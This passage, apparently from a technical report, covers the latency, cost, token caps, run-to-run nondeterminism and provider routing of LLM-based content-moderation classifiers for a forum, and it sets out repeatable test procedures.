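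An output check on the complete reply can't start until the chatbot finishes writing, after 4 seconds. With the same 0.34-second classifier, the user sees the first words after 4.34 seconds instead of 0.5. A faster classifier would barely help, because it could save at most 0.34 seconds. A classifier that scores the reply as the chatbot writes it, as one variant of Qwen3Guard does, avoids most of the wait. The operator can also check the reply in sections, but then pays for the policy again with every section.

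If the input check runs alongside the chatbot, the operator pays for the start of a reply even when the check rejects the prompt. Running the check first avoids that expense. Some guard models can score the prompt and reply in a single call, which saves money if the operator is willing to wait for the reply before judging either.

### Network calls and local runs

In HateDecide, Paschalides and colleagues also timed their models on HateCheck's short texts. They sent one text at a time and didn't count the time for model loading and warm-up. They reached Jev and the two GPT models over the internet and ran the others on their own server, which had an Nvidia T4 graphics processor (GPU) with 16 GB of memory. The GPT models ran with reasoning switched off and a cap of 64 output tokens.

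| Model | Where it ran | Median (ms) | p95 (ms) | Cost per 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | hosted | 336 | 537 | $0.033 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | hosted | 844 | 1,273 | $0.120 |
| GPT-6 Sol | hosted | 1,426 | 2,124 | $1.177 |
| Laya | local | 48 | 93 | not priced |
| Decider | local | 134 | 293 | not priced |
| CoPE | local | 266 | 277 | not priced |

The 97% saving the researchers report is for Jev compared with Sol. Compared with Luna, Jev saves about 72%. The researchers did not assign a cost to their server, so the local models have no price and the table cannot show whether Laya is cheaper than Jev.

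The hosted times include the trip across the network and any queue at the provider, while the local times include neither. The 288-millisecond difference between Laya and Jev therefore does not measure how much faster Laya computes. The latency chart from Artificial Analysis similarly mixes hosted and local times, since only the time for omni-moderation includes a trip across the network.

A second study of the same version of Jev shows how much the network affects latency. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) reports a median of 138 milliseconds, well under half of HateDecide's figure, although each request contained five questions. When Rafe and Das sent 40 of those requests from a cloud machine elsewhere, the median was 248 milliseconds, compared with 139 from the original location. A platform should therefore time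 a hosted classifier from where its own software will run.

Latency and cost do not always rise at the same rate. When Paschalides and colleagues split the hate-speech definition into separate questions, Jev's median time on HateCheck rose by 2%, but its cost rose by 64%. On the Dynamic dataset, which needed three questions, the cost rose by 139%. The latency of a local model built on Qwen3.5-4B rose from 184 to 344 milliseconds on HateCheck because it processed the questions one after another.

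Combining two classifiers mostly affects the slowest response times. In HateDecide's trial of sending the texts Laya was least confident about to Sol, referring 20% of texts would cost about $0.24 per 1,000 texts classified, at the HateCheck price. The median latency would stay close to Laya's 48 milliseconds, since the other 80% would stay on the server. The referred texts would take around 1.5 seconds, so the p95 would be roughly as high as Sol's. These are estimates, because the researchers did not time the combination.

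### Hosted against self-hosted

Rafe and Das also compared the cost of calling Jev with that of running open models. Their benchmark covers decision gates, the points in a program where a model picks one of a few options and the software acts on the choice. The main cost test covered invoices, customer service, security incidents and records of AI agents' activity. It didn't include content moderation, but the same cost arithmetic applies there.

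Jev charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output. For the open models, the researchers measured how long each decision took on an L4, a small data-centre GPU, and assumed that the GPU rents for $0.48 an hour. Accuracy in the table means agreement with another model's labels.

| Model | Cost per 1,000 decisions | Median per request (ms) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (hosted) | $0.0079 | 138 | 0.732 |
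| this-that-model-1.0 | $0.0020 | 71 | 0.597 |
| decider-2b | $0.0109 | 426 | 0.588 |
| Kev-9B | $0.0147 | 590 | 0.712 |
| Nimble-9B | $0.0532 | 2,056 | 0.685 |

The cheapest open model in the table costs a quarter as much as Jev but is 13.5 points less accurate. Kev-9B costs nearly twice as much as Jev and is about as accurate (the difference is not statistically significant). Self-hosting therefore did not save money at similar accuracy in this test. It might with software that processes several requests together, because these models handled one request at a time and a GPU usually gets through more work in batches.

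The open models' costs also assume a GPU that is busy all the time. A platform pays for a rented GPU by the hour whether or not comments arrive. If a decision costs $k$ on a fully occupied GPU, it costs $k/u$ when the GPU is busy for a share $u$ of the time. Self-hosting is cheaper than a hosted price $p$ only when

$$u > \frac{k}{p}.$$

To match Jev's price, the GPU running this-that-model-1.0 has to be busy about 25% of the time (0.0020/0.0079). Rafe and Das calculate that at that occupancy the model costs $0.0080 per thousand decisions, almost exactly what Jev costs. On a fully occupied GPU, it would stay cheaper than Jev until the rent reached $1.90 an hour. At $0.96 an hour, double the assumed rent, the GPU would have to be busy about half the time to match Jev's price.

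Few platforms have steady traffic. If a forum receives comments at four times its average rate in the evening and wants to check them without a queue, it needs enough GPUs for that peak. Those GPUs will be busy at most 25% of the time over the day. A spare machine for breakdowns lowers that figure further. Work that can wait, such as rechecking old posts, can fill some of the idle hours.

Renting one L4 at the assumed rate costs $11.52 a day. That would pay for almost 1.5 million decisions from Jev, but only 96,000 verdicts from gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at $120 per million. To match that hosted price, a self-hosted copy of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b would have to average just over one item per second, or about 170 output tokens per second. The platform would need to test whether a particular GPU can do this with acceptable delays. The rent also doesn't include the cost of the engineers who keep the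 service running.

### When an output cap removes the verdict

Reasoning can account for most of the cost of a decision. In the decision-gate test, Qwen3.6-27B cost $0.62 per thousand decisions when it reasoned first and $0.058 when Rafe and Das read its probabilities for the options directly. Its accuracy was no better with reasoning (0.721) than without it (0.733). Setting a low cap on output tokens to reduce the cost can leave an item without a verdict, because the cap usually covers hidden reasoning as well as the visible answer.

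Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested three reasoning models, o3, o4-mini and gemini-2.5-pro. Each had to rate the risk of 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts from 0 to 1 and reply with only a number. With a cap of 16 tokens, none of the models returned a valid score in 100 calls each. The usage records showed that they had used all 16 tokens on reasoning and returned empty replies. With a cap of 500, each model returned valid scores for 99 or 100 of the prompts, and those scores separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly.

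The caller's parser determines how an empty reply is scored. In an earlier screening run, Leong's software replaced each empty reply with a score of 1.0, meaning unsafe. Twelve of 31 models therefore appeared to rate everything as unsafe, and Leong at first suspected that their training had made them overcautious. A parser that filled in "safe" would have let every harmful prompt through. A test that measured only accuracy could have missed this failure, because on traffic that is 7% unsafe, a classifier that never answers and is counted as "safe" is right 93% of the time.

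A token cap chosen on harmless examples can fail mainly on harmful ones. With o3 at low reasoning effort, Leong found that half the harmless prompts got a valid score at a cap of 46 tokens, and 90% at about 59. For harmful prompts with an added string of characters, the corresponding caps were 117 and 164. At 80 tokens, only 13% of these harmful prompts got a score, while almost every harmless prompt would. The harmful prompts were also longer and stranger, so the test does not show that harmfulness itself caused the extra reasoning, but a forum would lose the verdicts whatever the cause.

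The evidence on newer models is less complete. When Leong repeated the screening with caps of at least 200 tokens, gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini still returned no valid score for any of ten harmful prompts. Gemini-3.1-pro-preview returned four empty replies out of ten, and gpt-5.2-chat returned two out of ten. In July and August 2026, gpt-5.5, gpt-5-mini and o4-mini again gave empty or non-numeric replies, although Leong did not record the cap for gpt-5.5. The cap may not be the only cause of these failures.

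By contrast, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol returned a valid answer for every text in HateDecide with a 64-token cap, but Paschalides and colleagues had switched reasoning off and required a fixed JSON format. That result supports tight caps for current models run with reasoning off. Neither study tested Luna or Sol with reasoning on and a 16-token cap, so callers should assume that combination can fail until a test shows otherwise.

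Longer replies can also fail to produce a usable verdict. In one test by Rafe and Das, models sorted requests into 150 categories, and Qwen3.6-27B added a description to the category name in 160 of 600 replies. The strict parser rejected all 160. Accepting the longer names raised measured accuracy from 0.683 to 0.907. Rafe and Das kept the strict result in their main tables and counted unreadable replies against the model.

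A low cap is therefore a poor way to save money on a reasoning classifier. Lowering the reasoning effort is safer, as long as the evaluator checks its effect on accuracy. A high cap adds no cost on items that don't use the extra tokens, and even 1,000 output tokens from gpt-oss-safeguard-20b cost only $0.0003. The caller should record an empty or cut-off reply as "no verdict" and retry it with a higher cap, because retrying at the same cap often means paying for the same failure again. If the retry also fails, the forum publishes or holds the comment according to its rule for unusable answers.

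### A test another team can repeat

The following procedure builds on the latency test by Artificial Analysis, which sent each model 20 unrecorded warm-up requests and then 450 fixed prompts, one at a time.

1. Choose several hundred items from the platform's traffic, with a realistic mix of lengths and enough unsafe items to show whether they take longer. Save the exact requests in a file and publish its checksum, as Rafe and Das did, so that another team can confirm it has the same file. If the texts are private, publish their token counts and a public substitute set.

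2. Write down the model version, provider, policy, reasoning effort, output cap, timeout and retry rule. Switch off automatic fallback to other providers. Note any setting meant to make answers repeatable, since it can slow the model.

3. Run the test from the region where the production software will run. For a self-hosted model, record the GPU, serving software and numerical precision, and time requests from a separate machine as well as from the server itself.

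4. Send the warm-up requests, then the fixed items one at a time. Report results with and without a cached policy separately. Repeat the run at the number of simultaneous requests expected at peak, because queues may not appear when only one request is in progress.

5. Repeat everything at different hours and on several days, and publish the times of the runs. A hosted service that is fast on Sunday morning may be slower on Monday afternoon.

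6. For every call, save the start time, time to first token, end time, input tokens, cached tokens, output tokens, reasoning tokens, reason for stopping, number of retries, charge and raw reply. Count a timeout as a request that took at least as long as the limit. Leaving timeouts out would make the tail look shorter than it is.

7. Report the median, p90, p95 and p99 of the time until a usable verdict, including retries. With 450 requests, the p99 depends on the four or five slowest, so a team that cares about it needs several thousand. Give the share of items that never got a verdict next to these figures, separately for safe and unsafe items.

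8. Calculate the cost per million items from the recorded tokens and compare it with the provider's bill. For self-hosting, give the hourly rent, the number of items per hour and the assumed occupancy, so that readers can substitute their own. Add the cost of reviewing false flags, using the specificity measured on the platform's content and its actual share of unsafe items.

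## Testing whether one endpoint repeats its verdicts

The football forum can send the same comment and policy to the same endpoint twice and get two different verdicts, even if nobody has changed the model. Some of this variation occurs because the model chooses tokens randomly. Where the provider allows it, the forum can prevent this by setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most likely token. The rest of the variation comes from the way the provider's machines do arithmetic.

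The main studies on this used mathematics problems, medical-device documents and software configuration files. The causes they describe also apply to safety classifiers, but the percentages they report may not.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee one answer

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit format that providers commonly use to run models. BF16 can represent 1 and about 1.0078, but nothing in between. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, and adding that to 1 rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first rounds down to 1, and then adding 0.0027 rounds down to 1 again. In the more precise 32-bit format, FP32, both orders give the same total.

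A model computes a huge number of sums for every token, and a GPU splits each sum among many parallel units. Providers also process several customers' requests together in a batch. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the software may split the sums differently depending on the batch size, which changes the order of addition. The model can therefore compute slightly different numbers for the forum's comment at a busy hour than at a quiet one.

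The most likely token is usually far enough ahead that this doesn't matter, but it can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under another set-up, "have" led 46.65% to 46.64%, so at temperature 0 the model wrote "have" instead of "know".

The same reasoning shows which verdicts are at risk. Suppose a classifier chooses between "unsafe" and "safe", and let $z_u$ and $z_s$ be the raw scores (logits) it computes for the two labels. The probability of "unsafe" is

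$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_u - z_s)}}.$$

If rounding changes the gap between the scores by a small amount $\delta$, $p$ changes by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$, a probability of 0.50 moves by 2.5 percentage points and a probability of 0.99 by only 0.1. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, saw this pattern when they ran prompts 50 times each on four open models. The raw scores varied by similar amounts across the whole range of probabilities, but the probabilities varied noticeably only between about 0.1 and 0.9. At temperature 0, a two-label verdict flips only if the rounding error reverses which label scores higher, so the items at risk are those with probabilities near 0.5.

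A model that reasons before it answers has many more chances to diverge between runs. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, a single-token label would change 0.1% of the time, but at least one token would change 14% of the time in 150 tokens of reasoning and 33% of the time in 400. After the first changed token, the model continues from different text, though it may still reach the same verdict.

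Mixture-of-experts models, including the gpt-oss models from which OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard, have another source of variation. Their layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and the model sends each token to the few that score highest for it. If two experts nearly tie, a rounding difference can send the token to a different one, which may change the later numbers far more than the rounding did. Some serving software also limits how many tokens from a batch each expert processes, so other customers' requests can affect which experts process a token. The models that Yuan, Fu and their colleagues tested have no experts, so their results don't show how much variation expert selection adds.

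### What seeds and fingerprints promise

Some providers let the caller set a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices but not the order in which numbers are added. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) quotes OpenAI as promising only "best effort" in its now-archived guide to the setting, and Anthropic as warning in its glossary that temperature 0 is not "fully deterministic".

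OpenAI introduced a response field called `system_fingerprint` alongside the seed. It holds a code for the configuration that produced the answer, so a new code means that something in the provider's set-up has changed. Two answers with the same code can still differ, because the other requests in the batch can affect an answer and the code doesn't identify them.

Many current models offer even less control. In Suzuki's tests, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 all rejected a temperature setting. The Gemini models accepted one, but according to Google's documentation, models from Gemini 3.6 Flash onward ignore it. Both OpenAI models accepted a seed, but their full output still varied on every prompt. A caller can't assume that sending "temperature 0, seed 0" removes random sampling.

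### Precision, hardware and batch size

Yuan and colleagues ran four open models at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. On AIME'24, a mathematics test, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups in BF16. The standard deviation was below 2 points for the two models without reasoning. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On the larger MATH500 test, the standard deviation was between 0.8 and 1.6 points for all four models.

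The wording varied much more than the scores. In BF16, over 90% of that reasoning model's MATH500 answers diverged at some point, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Accuracy stayed fairly steady, which suggests that most of the divergent texts still reached an equally good final answer, although changes that cancel out would not show up in the score. A safety evaluator should therefore compare verdicts separately from the text around them.

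Using four GPUs tended to produce more variation than using two, and results varied slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S. The evidence on batch size conflicts, but the studies measured different things. Yuan and colleagues found more variation with small batches when they changed the number of GPUs at each batch size. Fu and colleagues found more with large batches when they repeated a prompt alongside other questions on a single GPU. Neither result supports a general rule that small or large batches are safer.

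Running a model entirely in FP32 nearly removes the problem but doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues also built LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. A platform that runs its own model can use either option, but a customer of a hosted model usually can't choose the number format.

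### Two measures of agreement

Suppose an endpoint flags an item with probability $p$ on each run, independently of the other runs. Two runs disagree if one flags the item and the other doesn't:

$$P(\text{two runs disagree}) = 2p(1-p).$$

All of $n$ runs agree if every run flags the item or none does:

$$P(n\text{ runs agree}) = p^n + (1-p)^n.$$

At $p = 0.98$, two runs disagree 3.9% of the time, but 100 runs all agree only about 13% of the time. An endpoint with 96% agreement between two runs can therefore be as stable as one with 13% unanimity over 100 runs, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

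Converting one into the other for a whole test set doesn't work either, because $p$ differs from item to item. If 3% of items get either verdict with equal probability and the other 97% never change, the flip rate between two runs is 1.5%, and about 97% of items are unanimous over 100 runs. If every item instead had a $p$ of about 0.992, the flip rate would also be 1.5%, but only 47% of items would be unanimous. The forum could find the unstable items and treat them separately in the first case, but in the second, every comment would have a small chance of its verdict changing between runs.

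If there are more than two possible outcomes, such as several harm categories or a missing verdict, the chance that two runs disagree is $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the probability of outcome $k$.

### Fourteen endpoints over two days

In October 2026, Suzuki tested seven commercial models through two routes each, making 14 endpoints. Each of 70 prompts contained public documents about a blood glucose meter and asked whether they met a requirement. The possible labels were "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" and "Cannot determine". Suzuki sent every prompt five times on each of two consecutive days. Twelve of the 14 endpoints changed at least one label.

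The table shows some results from each endpoint's first day.

| Model | Route | Prompts with a changed label (of 70) | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini API | 0 | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude API | 4 | 3.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI API | 6 | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude API | 11 | 8.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI API | 14 | 10.3% |
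| GPT-6 Luna | Azure OpenAI | 18 | 13.7% |

The two measures differ in the last row. Luna through Azure changed its label at least once in five runs on 26% of prompts, but two runs of the same prompt gave different labels only 13.7% of the time.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model run at temperature 0 and without reasoning, so random sampling may explain much of the variation in the others. Even with those settings, its label changed on four prompts through the Claude API and on none through Bedrock, a difference that could be chance. Its full output changed on 31 prompts through the Claude API and 2 through Bedrock, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance.

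Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each prompt the same label in all five runs on a given day through each of Google's two routes. On the second day, the label differed from the first day's for one prompt through one route and two through the other, so a test confined to one day would have missed the changes. The model identifier had not changed. Suzuki could observe the service only from outside and doesn't say what caused the different labels.

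Suzuki repeated the test at the lowest reasoning setting on the eight endpoints that allowed it, and the number of prompts with a changed label rose on seven. For Luna through OpenAI's API, it rose from 14 to 42, possibly because without reasoning the label was among the first things the model wrote, so random sampling chose it almost directly. Reasoning gives the text more chances to diverge between runs, but it may also lead the model to the same label each time when its labels would otherwise vary.

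Most of these prompts were 12,000 to 500,000 characters long, far longer than a moderation request. Shorter prompts of around 8,000 characters gave steadier results, but Luna still changed its label on 7 of 49.

### Batch-invariant inference

Serving software can keep other customers' requests from affecting a result by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a method called batch-invariant inference. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) credits He and Thinking Machines Lab with a version that removes the variation on a given device and slows matrix multiplication by about 20%.

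Suzuki served Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, in this way on one GPU and sent it the same 70 prompts repeatedly over two days. It returned 700 outputs, and those for the same prompt were identical to the last byte. Since a server handling one request at a time might be stable anyway, Suzuki also sent the prompts from eight senders at once. The 350 outputs matched the earlier ones exactly with batch invariance on, but when it was off, the full output varied on 58 prompts and the label on 5. Batch invariance lengthened the concurrent run by 18%, from 55.9 to 65.9 minutes.

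This is strong evidence that batching caused the variation on that server, because Suzuki changed only one setting. But getting the same verdicts also requires the same type of GPU and the same software settings. When Suzuki ran a larger set of assessments on an H100 instead of the original RTX PRO 6000, 30 of the 650 items with identical prompts got a different label. A second H100 reproduced the first one's results exactly.

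A software setting that limits how many tokens the server processes in a single step also affected the output. Lowering it from 16,600 to 4,096 changed nothing when items arrived one at a time. When eight arrived at once, the output changed on 114 of 776 items in one run and 122 in another, but the label changed on only 6 and 8 items respectively. A platform that wants to reproduce its verdicts later therefore has to keep these settings as well as the weights.

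Suzuki's employer sells the system that uses this set-up, and nobody outside the company has reproduced the results yet. The software couldn't serve one of the other models, Qwen3.8-27B, in batch-invariant mode. When batch invariance works, it makes verdicts repeatable whether they are right or wrong.

### Scores near the threshold

*Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (Gheyi, Uchôa and colleagues, November 2026) looks more closely at which items' verdicts change. The researchers tested Jev, the hosted decision model that also appears in HateDecide. They gave it files that automate software tasks and asked whether each had a particular weakness, such as a missing time limit. Jev returned a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted 0.5 or more as "yes". They ran all 1,710 pairs of file and weakness three times.

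Jev gave the same label in all three runs on 1,661 pairs (97.13%). Each of the other 49 pairs had at least one score between 0.4 and 0.6. Scores varied between runs on 76.5% of pairs, usually by only about 0.01, so most of the changes didn't move a score across the threshold. The largest change was 0.31.

The verdicts varied across three runs for 2.87% of pairs, and the flip rate between two runs was 1.91%. When three yes-or-no verdicts aren't unanimous, exactly two of the three possible comparisons between them disagree, so the flip rate is always two-thirds of the share of pairs that vary.

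The other two decision models never changed a label in three runs. One was GPT Decisions, an OpenAI interface that returns scores from GPT-6 Luna, and its scores were identical in all three. Luna varied widely when it generated text for Suzuki. Reading a score directly should be steadier than sampling a written answer, though the tasks also differed.

A repeatable model can still react to irrelevant changes in the text. Gheyi and colleagues made edits that shouldn't affect the answer, such as adding neutral comments or changing the spacing. GPT Decisions then changed 54 labels (3.2%). In one case, a neutral comment moved a score from 0.03 to 0.76. They ran the edited files a day later, so an update by the provider could have contributed. That explanation doesn't apply to Tev1 4B, which ran on the researchers' own computer and changed 61 labels. Two forum users who post the same threat with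 different punctuation might therefore get different verdicts, even from a perfectly repeatable endpoint.

### A repeat-run test

The forum needs two sets of its own comments. A random sample of about 1,000 shows how often verdicts change in ordinary traffic. If two runs disagree on 20 of them, the flip rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3% to 3.1%. A second set of about 200 comments near the threshold shows how unstable the difficult cases are. The forum has to keep the two results separate, because the second set is chosen in a way that overstates how often verdicts change in ordinary traffic.

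If the classifier returns scores, the forum can start with comments that score within 0.1 or 0.2 of its threshold. If it returns only labels, the forum can run a larger sample ten times and keep the comments whose verdict changes. It should then measure their instability on new runs, because the first ten were used to select them and will exaggerate it. For a reasoning model, the probability of the final label is a poor guide to instability, because the model has often settled on an answer before it writes the label.

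Testing a single item can take many runs. Suzuki points out that five identical verdicts rule out only a chance above 45% that the verdict changes on any given run. The next table gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing both verdicts at least once.

| Chance of the less common verdict | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |

A reasonable schedule has one session at a quiet hour and one at a busy hour on each of five days, including a weekend day. Sending the random sample once per session and the near-threshold set three times gives 10 runs of the sample and 30 of the near-threshold set. Those 16,000 calls would cost about $2 at the earlier estimate of $120 per million items.

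Every request must go to the same endpoint and contain the same bytes, and any feature that returns a stored answer to a repeated request must be off. Some chat templates insert the current date into the prompt. A platform that runs its own model can fix that date. Other callers should check whether the provider adds one, because they could otherwise mistake the effect of a new date for a change in the service.

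For each call, the forum should save the raw answer, the score, the parsed verdict, the time, the number of cached tokens and any fingerprint. "No verdict" counts as a separate outcome. The number of cached tokens matters because Suzuki found a link between caching and whether two outputs differed through the Gemini API, though not through OpenAI's routes.

If $k$ of an item's $n$ runs return "unsafe" and the rest return "safe", the share of pairs of runs that disagree is

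$$\frac{2k(n-k)}{n(n-1)}.$$

An item with 27 "unsafe" verdicts and 3 "safe" ones therefore has a disagreement rate of 18.6%. The average of this rate over the random sample estimates the flip rate. The forum should calculate it separately for runs in the same session, on the same day and on different days. If runs on different days disagree clearly more often than runs on the same day, something probably changed between those days, which more runs on a single day wouldn't have revealed. Publishing $k$ and $n$ for every item lets other teams calculate either measure of agreement.

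Finally, the forum can send a copy of each comment with a harmless edit, such as an extra space, in the same sessions as the original. If the verdicts on the copy and the original differ more often than repeated verdicts on the original do, the classifier is sensitive to the edit.

### Majority votes and human review

One way to steady a verdict is to run the classifier three times and take the majority. If the runs are independent, the majority says "unsafe" with probability

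$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

Taking the majority verdict of three runs works best where the verdict was already fairly stable. At $p = 0.98$, it reduces the chance that two verdicts disagree from 3.9% to 0.24%. At $p = 0.6$, the chance falls only from 48% to 46%, and even a vote of 11 runs leaves it at 37%. Votes taken within a few minutes also can't remove a difference between days. Five votes from Gemini 3.8 Flash would have been unanimous on each day, but the label would have differed between the two days.

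In the study by Gheyi and colleagues, voting across repeated runs tripled Jev's cost but didn't improve its accuracy. F1 went from 79.69% to 79.64%. Most of Jev's mistakes were the same in every run, so voting couldn't correct them.

Sending borderline items to a person makes more sense, because a moderator can consider context that the classifier lacks. In the same study, Jev was wrong on 49.0% of the pairs whose label changed between runs, compared with 17.6% of the stable pairs. But the unstable pairs accounted for only 7.6% of its errors, so reviewing them would have missed most of the mistakes. The forum still needs to check a sample of confident verdicts.

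If 2% of a million comments fall near the threshold, reviewing them costs about $3,300 at the wage and review time assumed earlier. Running the classifier three times on every comment would add $240. The forum can use its repeat-run data to find the narrowest score range that contains most of the comments whose verdicts change between runs, and send moderators only the comments in that range.

Moderators will also disagree on some of these comments, as the researchers in the Bluesky study did. The forum should therefore store the moderator's decision and apply it whenever someone posts the same text under the same policy. Users then get the same result each time, even if the endpoint's verdict changes.

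## Choosing and fixing the provider

The repeat-run test sends every request to one endpoint. A forum that calls gpt-oss-safeguard-20b through a router doesn't do this by default, because the router may send one comment to Groq and the next to Amazon Bedrock. The two providers can return different verdicts on the same comment, even though both host a model with the same name and, presumably, the same published weights.

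### How OpenRouter chooses

OpenRouter chooses providers based on measurements of recent traffic. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, as of late November 2026, the router compares providers on price, output speed, time to first token, failed requests and how often they turn requests away for lack of capacity. The price is what customers pay after savings from caching. The router also checks whether a provider's tool calls (structured requests to run outside software) are well formed.

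For each request, the router picks a provider at random, weighted by its share of traffic. Providers close to the best get most of the traffic, and weaker ones keep a small share so that any improvement can be detected. A provider with far more errors than the others gets no traffic until it recovers. If a request fails, the router draws again from the remaining providers, and the forum receives only the successful response.

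None of these measurements tests whether a safety verdict is right. A provider that quickly and cheaply returned "safe" for every comment would do well on all of them.

The odds can also change within minutes. If Groq runs short of capacity every evening, Bedrock will judge more of the evening comments, and a difference between the two providers will look like a difference between daytime and evening comments, even in a large sample.

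The selection method itself changed in autumn 2026. In mid-October, OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* still described a simpler rule, under which the router favoured providers without a significant outage in the previous 30 seconds. Among the cheapest of these, it chose provider $i$, with price $c_i$, with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{1/c_i^2}{\sum_j 1/c_j^2}.$$

A provider charging $1 was therefore nine times as likely to get a request as one charging $3. A forum using the default settings moved from this rule to the new one without changing its code.

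Some settings in the request limit which providers the router can choose. If the forum asks for JSON in a fixed schema and only some providers support that, the router uses only those. It also avoids providers that can't produce an answer as long as the requested maximum. Most other settings don't affect the choice. For example, a provider that doesn't support a seed can still receive the request and will ignore the seed. The forum can prevent this by setting `require_parameters` to true, which excludes providers that don't support every setting in the request. That doesn't help when a provider accepts a setting and then ignores it, as Google does with temperature on recent Gemini models.

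### Sticky sessions

OpenRouter's *Prompt Caching* describes sticky routing, which keeps related requests on one provider, instead of choosing a provider anew each time, so that they can reuse its cache. Sticky routing starts after a request has used cached text, and only if the provider charges less for cached input than for new input.

By default, the router identifies a conversation by a hash (a short code computed from a text) of the first system message and the first message after it. For the football forum, the second message is the comment, so the router treats each new comment as a new conversation and draws a provider for it separately, even though the policy never changes.

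However, identical comments produce the same hash, so sending one comment 100 times to see how much providers differ may mostly test one provider. A fair comparison has to name each provider in turn.

A caller can also attach a `session_id`. After the first successful request with that ID, the router sends later ones to the same provider. This doesn't pin the provider, because the router moves the session to another one if the first becomes unavailable.

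### Settings that fix the provider

OpenRouter accepts several routing instructions with each request, and most of them leave something open.

| Setting | Effect | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| `order` | Tries the named providers in sequence | Other providers step in if all of them fail |
| `only` | Excludes every provider not named | The router chooses if two or more remain |
| `allow_fallbacks: false` | Stops the router from trying a backup | Without `order` or `only`, the router still picks the provider |
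| `sort` | Ranks providers by price, throughput or latency | The ranking changes with prices and speeds |
| `quantizations` | Keeps endpoints with the listed precision | Providers with the same precision can differ in other ways |

To fix the choice, the forum needs to list one entry in `order` and set `allow_fallbacks` to false. The entry should be as specific as possible, because one provider can run several endpoints for a model. DeepInfra, for example, offers Gemma 4 31B as `deepinfra/fp8` and `deepinfra/turbo`, and `deepinfra` matches both. Some endpoint names also include a region. The model's page on OpenRouter has a button for copying the exact name.

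The forum can check afterwards which provider answered. Each answer has an ID, and OpenRouter's *Get request & usage metadata for a generation* explains how to use it to retrieve the answer's record. In a sample record, the field `provider_name` contains the name of a hosting company, Infermatic. The field `provider_responses` records each attempt, including any fallbacks. A company name doesn't identify the exact endpoint, so the forum should also save the routing instructions it sent.

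### Who hosted gpt-oss-safeguard-20b

OpenRouter listed only Groq as a provider for this model on 18 November 2026, but by 20 November it also listed Amazon Bedrock. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, includes the model in its own Bedrock catalogue. These listings don't show who hosted the model earlier in the year.

A forum with default settings therefore gained a second provider within two days, while its code and the model name stayed the same. OpenRouter's rows from 20 November had no company names, but one had the prices that Groq had charged two days earlier.

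| | Amazon Bedrock | Groq |
|---|---|---|
| Input, per million tokens | $0.070 | $0.075 |
| Output, per million tokens | $0.20 | $0.30 |
| Cached input, per million tokens | none listed | $0.0375 |
| Latency | 0.36 s | 0.17 s |
| Tokens per second | 212 | 603 |
| Uptime | 99.30% | 81.30% |
| Share of tokens | 28.4% | 71.6% |

A million items, each with 1,000 input tokens and 150 output tokens, would cost $100 at Bedrock and $120 at Groq without caching. At those prices, the October rule would have sent about 59% of requests to Bedrock, roughly twice its actual share of tokens. A method that favors faster providers could explain the difference, since each item would take about 1.1 seconds at Bedrock and 0.4 at Groq. But the token shares also include customers who had pinned Groq, and Bedrock had only just appeared, so the shares don't establish the probability that any one request would go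 to either provider.

### One comment with and without a pinned provider

Suppose the forum submits "Somebody should break his legs before Saturday" on 20 November, with its policy, a temperature of 0, a seed and a JSON schema. With default settings, the request might go as follows.

1. The router looks for endpoints that support a JSON schema and finds that both do.
2. It checks whether the same policy and comment recently went to a provider that still has them cached. The comment is new, so there is no match.
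3. It draws a provider at random and gets Groq.
4. Groq returns an error because it is out of capacity, so the router sends the request to Bedrock.
5. Bedrock runs the model. If it doesn't support the seed, it ignores it.
6. The forum receives a JSON answer and parses it as "unsafe". Unless it also saves the provider's name, its log will contain only the verdict and `openai/gpt-oss-safeguard-20b`.

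To pin the provider, the forum adds these lines to the request, assuming that `groq` is the exact endpoint name:

```json
"provider": {
  "order": ["groq"],
  "allow_fallbacks": false,
  "require_parameters": true
}
```

Now only Groq can judge the comment. If Groq is out of capacity or doesn't support the seed, the forum gets an error instead of a verdict, because no other provider may take the request. This is inconvenient, but the forum learns that the seed is unsupported before relying on it when it has no effect.

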